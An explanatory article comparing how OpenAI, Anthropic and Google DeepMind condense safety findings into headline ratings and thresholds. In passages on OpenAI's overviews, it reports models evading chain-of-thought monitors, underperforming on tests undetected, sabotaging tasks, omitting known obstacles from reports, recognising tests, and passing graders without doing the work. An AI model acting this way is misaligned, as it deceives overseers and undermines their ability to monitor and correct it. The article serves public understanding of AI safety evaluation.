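# Risk ratings and safety levels at the top of AI system cards

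## What the ratings at the top of a system card are

A system card is the document that an AI company publishes with a new model to report its safety tests, safeguards and limitations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish system cards with their major models. Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, publishes much the same material under other names. The documents are long, so each company condenses its safety findings into a few headline ratings. A rating may be a level such as "High", a threshold that the model does or does not meet, or a phrase such as "very low" risk. These ratings mean little without the rules behind them, which each company sets out separately in its safety framework.

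### Card, framework and threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, begins with an overview, then covers the training data, the controls on the model's use inside the company, and a long series of tests. Some tests measure how safely the model handles requests for harmful help, and others measure how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of its refusals) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads while working). Another part covers alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. The tests for the most dangerous abilities come late, in section 10. Outside bodies did some of the testing, including the nonprofit SecureBio, which tested the model's biological abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which studied abilities that could help the model evade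 monitoring.

A card can also change after publication. OpenAI published this one on September 3, 2026, and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct health benchmark scores from a misconfigured test.

Anthropic's cards cover more topics, with chapters on general performance and on "model welfare", the question of whether the model has interests of its own that deserve care. Google DeepMind puts the full results in safety reports and a summary in shorter model cards, according to its *Frontier Safety* page.

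A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. A card covers one release, while the framework applies to successive models until the company revises it. The three frameworks discussed here are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI may soon replace its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was being written. The companies wrote these rules for themselves, but lawmakers have since built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, lists California's SB-53, New York's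 RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that rely on such frameworks.

The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much of what a card contains therefore doesn't affect a framework rating. For example, when Anthropic tested the model it released in June 2026, sold as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it found that some responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had become worse than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes this finding in its summary, but no threshold in the company's framework corresponds to it.

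A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give a "novice", someone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could find that year would not meet the threshold, even if its answers looked alarming.

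No company can test such an ability directly, because doing so would mean making a weapon. Testers instead use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and the company then judges whether the results are enough to conclude that the model has the ability described. This formal decision is called the determination. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the test results and weighs them with other evidence. A headline rating such as "High in biology" is therefore a judgment by people inside the company rather than a direct measurement.

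### Ability, protection and remaining risk

The headline rating on a system card may describe what the model can do, which safeguards the company has applied, or how much risk is left. In OpenAI's scheme, "High" refers to the model's level of ability, although it sounds like a measure of danger.

Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Against malicious users, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse, monitoring to catch people who get help anyway, and limiting access to customers it trusts. It plans separately for theft of the model and for a model that causes harm on its own. Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. OpenAI's framework covers capability and safeguards in separate reports. The Capabilities Report describes what the model can do, and the Safeguards Report describes the protections, their measured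 effect and the residual risk. In its notes on the 2025 revision, the company adds that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

An invented case makes the difference plain. A company finishes a model that can break into the computers running a town's water supply when someone simply orders it to. The company's framework has a threshold for that ability. Before release, the company adds a filter that stops 99 of every 100 such requests in testing, offers the unfiltered version only to security firms whose identity it has checked, and pays a team to watch for attempts that slip through. It could now truthfully print any of these at the top of its card:

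- Cyber capability: High.
- Safeguards: Level 3 protections applied.
- Risk of severe harm: low.

A reader who sees only the rating may conclude from "High" that the release is reckless, or wrongly conclude from "low" that the model is too weak to do damage.

Suppose next that somebody discovers a wording that gets past the filter half the time. The risk rises, but the capability rating is still High because the model has not changed. The company has removed none of its protections, so the Level 3 rating also stays in place until someone tests them again. A far weaker model might be released with no filter because it could not break into anything worth protecting. Its risk might also be rated "low", but because of its limited capability rather than its protections.

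Anthropic sells such a pair, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, whereas organisations must apply for Mythos. In the June 2026 version, classifiers (programs that screen requests for dangerous topics) passed cybersecurity questions from Fable 5 to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). A single statement about the underlying model's capability covers both products, even though a stranger with bad intentions would get very different help from each.

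Companies test capability with the protections off, so a capability rating may describe a model that ordinary customers never get to use. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to estimate the most that a determined attacker could extract. Anthropic chooses between Mythos and Fable for each test and notes which it used. Testing without protections is the right way to judge what would happen if the safeguards failed or a thief copied the model, but the results are a poor guide to what the product will usually do for the public.

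Ratings of residual risk rest on the most supporting argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Several concern the models' behaviour, for instance that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Others concern safeguards, and Anthropic calls catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways in which things could go wrong. The final rating is only a word or two long and can be no more certain than these claims.

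### How each company words its verdict

OpenAI gives each category of danger its own level. Anthropic names a threshold and reports whether the model meets it. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment in words, and the corrected edition of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates it "very low". Google DeepMind calls a threshold a critical capability level, or CCL. Below it, the company sets an alert threshold, a test result that warns that the model may soon reach the CCL. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has examples of both.

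| Company | Form of the verdict | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A level per category | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, below High in AI self-improvement | Capability |
| Anthropic | A named threshold met or not met, plus a risk word | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026: treated as CB-1, judged not to cross CB-2, alignment risk "very low" | Capability for the thresholds, residual risk for the word |
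| Google DeepMind | A CCL or alert threshold reached or not reached | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: cybersecurity alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Capability, with expected harm written into some thresholds |

The terms are easy to misread. "Critical" is the higher of OpenAI's two levels, but Google DeepMind calls every threshold on its list of CCLs "critical", including the lowest. Anthropic also has a numbered scale, the AI Safety Level (ASL). In its recent cards, a phrase like "ASL-3" describes protections, such as the classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and is not a grade for the model.

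Google DeepMind's verdicts are the hardest to classify as judgments of capability or of risk. The company defines a CCL in terms of capability, as the level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. However, its first CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires that the model's help lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind has also written that it now assesses expected harm in the real world more directly than it used to. A verdict of "not reached" is therefore partly an estimate of what attackers would manage to do with the model.

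OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, has no word rating the risk. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a model rated High in a capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the release itself is the closest thing to a risk verdict. The levels can change quickly between models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released to the public at High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, according to the passage of its card reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates capabilities from safeguards, and the levels apply to the capabilities.

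The words used to rate a model's risk and the model's position relative to thresholds can change independently. In September 2026, Anthropic again placed its newest model between CB-1 and CB-2, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described alignment risk as "low rather than very low".

### Two pages and three hundred

The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a two-page executive summary and a contents list that runs to page 316. Some of the card's pages don't bear on the ratings, including more than fifty on general performance in tasks such as legal work and reading charts, and over thirty on model welfare. The chapters on the framework's own risk assessments and on cybersecurity together take up about 54 pages.

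Even so, the ratings condense a lot of material. Anthropic devotes about sixteen pages to its chemical and biological evaluations and two sentences of the summary to the result. The verdict on alignment risk takes one sentence, while the detailed alignment assessment, which is part of the evidence for it, takes nearly 120 pages. Such lengths are normal for Anthropic. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, puts the September card at more than 200 pages and treats that as routine.

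OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is a little longer, with seven numbered points and roughly 800 words at the start of a card with more than fifty figures. The first point gives the Critical rating in cybersecurity. The seven points leave out the High rating in biology and chemistry and the finding on AI self-improvement, which are both in section 10. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro has a table with a line or two of findings for each of five areas, and the verdict for all five is "CCL not reached".

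Some doubts do appear in the summary. In the June summary, Anthropic adds that its verdict on CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader who remembers only "does not cross CB-2" misses both points. Summaries can also contain errors. For sixteen days the same summary gave alignment risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low", until Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. The error was small, and it made the model sound riskier than the company's own assessment did. But someone who read only the two pages of the summary could not have noticed it, or a larger error in the other direction. This leaves the questions of whether the short verdict matches the detailed results and what it leaves out.

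## OpenAI's ratings: from a four-level scorecard to High and Critical

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, are the top half of an older scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, used four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) for each of four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI committed to recording the levels in a scorecard, which would determine whether it could release a model or develop it further.

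### The 2023 scorecard

In the CBRN category, a model at Low was about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. At Medium, it gave meaningful help to people who were already experts. At High, it could help someone with an introductory university course in biology create a threat, or help an expert develop a new one. At Critical, anyone could create a known threat with its help, an expert could develop a highly dangerous new one, or the model could carry out the whole process itself through connected laboratory equipment. The persuasion levels ranged from content as persuasive as a low-quality article, through content as persuasive as a typical op-ed, to content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

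Each category had two scores, one before mitigations and one after. Testers were to determine the first using versions of the model without protections, including some with extra training for the misuse in question, and the second by running the same tests on the protected model. OpenAI illustrated this with an invented scorecard that had a column for each score. There, mitigations lowered persuasion and autonomy from Medium to Low, while cybersecurity and CBRN were Low from the start. A fifth row, for dangers that OpenAI had not yet identified, was also Low in both columns, though it is hard to see what evidence could support that rating.

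OpenAI could release a model only if its scores after mitigations were Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were High or lower. A model that scored High before mitigations could therefore still be released if safeguards, which could include restricting access to trusted parties, lowered its score to Medium. OpenAI also had to strengthen its security against theft of any model that scored High before mitigations. If a model scored Critical before mitigations, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start a task at that level of risk unless explicitly told to.

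*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the beta, welcomed the document but called it vague in several places. It also argued that the Critical thresholds were too high, because a mistake at that level could mean losing everything.

### GPT-4o's scorecard

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) applies this scheme to a model that works with text, images and speech. The Safety Advisory Group recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion before mitigations and Low for the other three categories.

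OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity, and the test results clearly support that rating. OpenAI tested the model on 172 tasks from hacking competitions, in which the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. With ten attempts at each task, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. It often started with a sensible strategy but could not change course when that strategy failed.

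The biology results are harder to interpret. OpenAI asked experts and novices questions about making a biological threat, and randomly assigned them to answer using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. It also ran an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to omit. GPT-4o scored 69% on this test when testers took the consensus of ten answers. OpenAI's written account does not explain what score would have meant Medium. The tests it describes cover only biology, although the category also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

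For autonomy, the scores ranged from 0% to 95%:

- On tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 trials.
- On coding questions from OpenAI's own job interviews, it reached 95% when it had 100 attempts at each.
- On SWE-Bench, a test built from real software problems, it solved 19% at the first attempt.
- On machine learning tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, it succeeded in none of ten trials.

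The definition of Medium requires a model to complete varied chains of actions "robustly", and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o could not. Staff also read records of individual runs and found that some had passed the automatic grader even though the model had not done the task. In one, the model started a web server as instructed but never connected it to the AI model meant to answer requests.

Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o was rated above Low. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put text "marginally" into Medium under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance. Speech was rated Low. Among more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as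 much as human recordings did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as human ones. A week later, both effects had almost disappeared.

The overall score was the highest level in any category, so GPT-4o's was Medium. This rule is sensible for safety, since an average could hide one dangerous category among three harmless ones, but it makes the overall score uninformative on its own. GPT-4o's Medium came entirely from political writing, and a reader who saw only that word might well have thought it referred to hacking or weapons. The overall score also omitted the category rating's qualification "borderline". Because no category exceeded Medium even before mitigations, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release the model without showing that any safeguard worked.

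### What version 2 changed

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of the framework and dropped Low and Medium, saying that these levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is mostly right, since the beta's special duties began at High. But Medium was the highest score after mitigations at which OpenAI could release a model. Version 2 instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, calls this standard "super vague" because the same phrase would suit any level of danger. The critique welcomes the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company, a danger the beta covered in a single sentence.

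OpenAI also changed the categories. It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories remain: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which was one part of the former autonomy category. The other parts, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not rate. Nuclear and radiological weapons also became a research category, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

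OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that persuasion does not fit the criteria, which focus on severe harm, and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. The company addresses persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products in political campaigns, and investigations of influence operations. In 2023, however, OpenAI had written that a model rated High in persuasion could "dramatically affect elections", and that one rated Critical would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. The company did not explain why it no longer considered such outcomes severe enough.

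OpenAI replaced the scorecard with the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Capabilities Report as the scorecard's new name, but the report has no column for risk after mitigations. OpenAI had come to regard rerunning the capability tests on a model with safeguards as a "flawed approach". The objection is reasonable, because a model that refuses every question will fail a test of weapons knowledge, but the low score does not show how much effort an attacker would need to get past the refusals. The estimate of residual risk in the Safeguards Report now replaces the score after mitigations.

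Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI promises to publish information about its tests, its reasoning and, for models at High or above, its safeguards, but it may summarise or redact this information. The GPT-4o card gave levels for persuasion and for autonomy as a whole, along with an overall score, and it distinguished Low from Medium. With the same test results today, GPT-4o would be below High in cybersecurity and biology, and its persuasion result would have no rating. OpenAI promised independent audits of the scorecard tests in the beta. In version 2, it promises outside testing of capabilities only where it thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible.

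OpenAI's broader reason for the rewrite was that its models would soon be dangerous enough to need safeguards. Earlier models, it argued, had been safe to release because of their limitations. On that view, distinguishing Low from Medium was of little use, and the company needed to work out which protections would be enough. This is a good argument for adding a Safeguards Report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to drop the lower levels, which showed the public how fast a model was approaching High.

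Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. The safeguards for a High rating can therefore change even though the definition of High stays the same.

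*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an academic analysis, finds that the framework requests evaluations but does not strictly require them, and lets the chief executive decide whether they take place. Under Version 2, the chief executive or a delegate makes final decisions and may act without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse their decisions. The beta had the same arrangement, so this weakness predates the two-level system.

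The beta made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for updating the scorecard. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What High and Critical mean

In version 2, a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines both levels for each category.

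In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that US health authorities consider most dangerous. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to suitable tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI associates Critical with millions of possible deaths.

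In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

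These definitions differ from those of 2023. The beta's first route to Critical in cybersecurity required working exploits "across all software projects", a much higher bar than "many" critical systems. The biology thresholds, by contrast, rose in version 2. A model that enabled anyone to make a known weapon was Critical under the beta but is now only High. GPT-6 Astra's ratings of Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology use the 2025 wording, so neither is directly comparable with the levels on the old scorecard.

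At Critical, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical standard". Version 2 describes security controls and example safeguards only for High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI faced a test of this rule in the summer of 2026, while it was developing Astra. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical for the model. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls, but did not announce a halt to all work on the model. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one form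 of training for its latest models, and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI took these steps partly because another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

In the same post, OpenAI promised a revised framework. But when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it still linked to the April 2025 version, and the company released the model two days later. OpenAI had by then specified much stronger controls, and may regard them as its Critical standard. But the April 2025 framework contains no such standard, so outsiders had no agreed text to check the controls against.

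### The ratings from o3 to GPT-6.2

The table gives the ratings of selected models since version 2. "Below High" covers the beta's Low and Medium levels.

| Model | Release | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Below High | High, as a precaution | Below High |
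| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | Below High | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High | High |

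The cybersecurity rating rose from High in February 2026 to Critical in September. In biology and chemistry, every model in the table since ChatGPT agent has had the same rating, so readers have to look at the test results to see how much more capable the later models are. The GPT-6.2 card has separate headings for tests of High and Critical biological capabilities, and results under the Critical heading can show progress that doesn't change the rating.

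### The Safety overview

The newest feature at the top of OpenAI's cards is a numbered list of findings, which began with the cards for GPT-5.6. The preview card listed the "five most important things to know", and the main card listed six. Both cards gave the ratings in all three categories just before the list. With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the list became a "Safety overview" of seven points, and the opening no longer gave the complete set of ratings.

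In four of the seven points in its overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, is better aligned by the company's measures, behaves more safely in browsers and workplace software, and responds more safely to high-risk requests. In two other points, OpenAI announces the Critical rating and the protections that go with it, and describes wider monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

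The remaining point, the longest of the seven, is that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

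As Mowshowitz summarises it, the overview for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol has a higher proportion of bad news. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, and OpenAI responded by adjusting what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors. The overview also covers the models' cybersecurity abilities, GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in AI self-improvement, and protections against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers.

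A scorecard could not have included most of this. The framework does not rate how easily people can monitor a model, so a decline there would not have changed a rating. The overview also describes each finding, whereas the scorecard gave only a level. The overview's weakness is that OpenAI chooses its subjects anew for each model. The scorecard had the same rows every time, so a blank row would have stood out. A reader who finds nothing about biology in Astra's overview can't tell whether the rating is unchanged, the results were reassuring, or OpenAI had more important things to report.

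A level compares a model with a written definition, while most of the overview compares it with the previous model. For example, the overview describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the card's detailed results, OpenAI reports that the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell to about one-eighteenth of their former rate. If anything, the phrase understates the improvement. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, and human attackers may find methods that it did not. The overview includes neither the numbers nor this caveat.

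OpenAI published Astra's overview both in the card and on a separate page, and the two versions differ. In the card, the point on alignment ends with a sentence about the limits of the evidence, including that a model may recognise when it is being tested. The separate page lacks that sentence, which matches changes OpenAI made to the card's alignment section on September 9.

Not every OpenAI card opens this way. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, begins with an ordinary introduction. OpenAI has also changed where it puts the full ratings. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the overview is on page 4 and the assessment under the framework is on page 71. In the GPT-6.2 card, the assessment comes near the front, soon after the overview, and opens with the ratings of both models.

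## Anthropic's ratings: from AI Safety Levels to named thresholds

OpenAI dropped all but the top two levels of its scale. Anthropic kept its numbered AI Safety Levels, which originally graded models, but now uses them to name sets of protections. It judges the models themselves against separately named thresholds.

### Levels borrowed from biosafety

Anthropic (2023) introduced the levels in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take with dangerous organisms. The scale ran as follows:

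- ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.
- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous ability. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its current model, at this level.
- ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.
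- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet.

Each level required measures for storing a model safely and for releasing it. If a model's abilities advanced faster than the protections, Anthropic had to pause training or delay the release. Under one trigger, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at 50% of the tasks on a published list. Anthropic also had to count abilities the model could gain from further training that cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

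Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with biosafety has a weakness, because the highest biosafety levels cover organisms that exist, whereas the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had built. It therefore promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to stay one level ahead after that.

The term "ASL" was ambiguous from the start. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures and that "ASL-3 model" was a convenient shorthand. But the main text formally defined an ASL-3 model by what the model could do. The ambiguity did little harm in 2023 because an ASL-3 model was by definition one that needed ASL-3 measures, so anyone who knew a model's level knew both its abilities and the protection it needed.

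### How the level came to mean the safeguards

Anthropic separated the two in October 2024, with version 2.0. ASL now referred only to safeguards, and capability thresholds described the models. Each threshold had its own required safeguards, so that Anthropic could respond to a particular ability instead of assigning the whole model to a category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) has the fullest set of thresholds from this period:

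| Threshold | Ability | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 for both deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 for both, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 for security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
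| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability | At least ASL-4 for security |

The threshold numbers no longer match the ASL numbers. A model at AI R&D-4 needs ASL-3 security, but the policy does not require ASL-3 deployment measures for it. Calling it "an ASL-3 model" would leave a reader unsure which threshold it had met and which protections it had.

Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. A model could therefore be under ASL-3 protections because it was dangerous or because Anthropic could not establish that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive these protections, got them in May 2025 as a precaution. Calling it an "ASL-3 model" in the 2023 sense overstated Anthropic's findings, though "model under ASL-3 protections" was accurate.

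The requirements of a level could change too. In the same month, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued, plausibly, that the danger at CBRN-3 came from many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. "ASL-3" therefore referred to a different standard in June 2025 than in April 2025.

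Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument, made for each model, that the model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new dangers. The change meant that outsiders could no longer compare a result with a pass mark that Anthropic had published before seeing the result.

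### The dispute over ASL-4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, it had not published the definition of ASL-4 that it promised in 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published the same day, concluded that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. When a commenter repeated the charge online, an Anthropic employee called it false. The employee listed CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the ASL-4 thresholds and said Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both and ruled them out. The employee was wrong to include AI R&D-4, which required only ASL-3 security. The AI R&D threshold tied to ASL-4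 was AI R&D-5. The employee agreed that the terminology was confusing.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define both the dangerous capabilities at ASL-4 and the tests that would warn of them. By the spring of 2025 it had described each capability in a sentence and left the safeguards for a future update. In the changelog to version 2.1 of the policy, dated March 31, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the tests. It explained that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

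Anthropic dropped the promise and disclosed this several weeks before the release. It is fair to say the company did so "quietly" on its web page about past versions, which did not clearly mention the change, but not in the changelog.

The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. Anthropic can change any of them, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must first propose the change. The board must then approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to hold the company accountable.

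Anthropic mainly gave up the chance to write a detailed ASL-4 Standard before it had a finished model to sell. When it announced that it had ruled out the need for that standard for Opus 4, it could only mean that the model lacked certain abilities, because there was no detailed standard to apply. If the tests had found those abilities, Anthropic would have had to write the standard while the model awaited release, much as OpenAI did with its Critical standard in 2026.

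### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3 in February 2026. In April, it assessed the first model under that version, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model's card, Anthropic described the new approach as placing less emphasis on yes-or-no findings about thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

This is only partly true of the policy itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has a table of four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic must still discuss whether it believes it has crossed them. The larger change is in the consequences of crossing one. Version 2 required a particular ASL Standard for any model that crossed a threshold. For each threshold, version 3 lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors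 and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under most of the industry recommendations, a developer should give "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not commit to meeting those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones paused, the least careful would set the pace. The change also makes the verdict on a threshold less useful to outsiders, who could previously tell from it which safety standard was required.

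The planned response to novel biological weapons shows the difference. In 2025, Anthropic expected its higher weapons threshold to require ASL-4. Its own plan in 2026 is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The industry column includes stronger measures, such as security that can stop well-resourced attackers. ASL-4 is no longer part of the plan, but the 2025 and 2026 thresholds are worded differently, so the change is not simply a reduction.

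In an appendix, Anthropic explains that it still uses ASLs for the protections on existing models. It found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models. Anthropic therefore dropped ASL-4 before any version of the policy had set out the ASL-4 safeguards in detail. The ASL-3 protections still in use include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft.

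### CB-1 and CB-2

The names CB-1 and CB-2 appear in Anthropic's system cards. In the policy, the same thresholds are called "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production.

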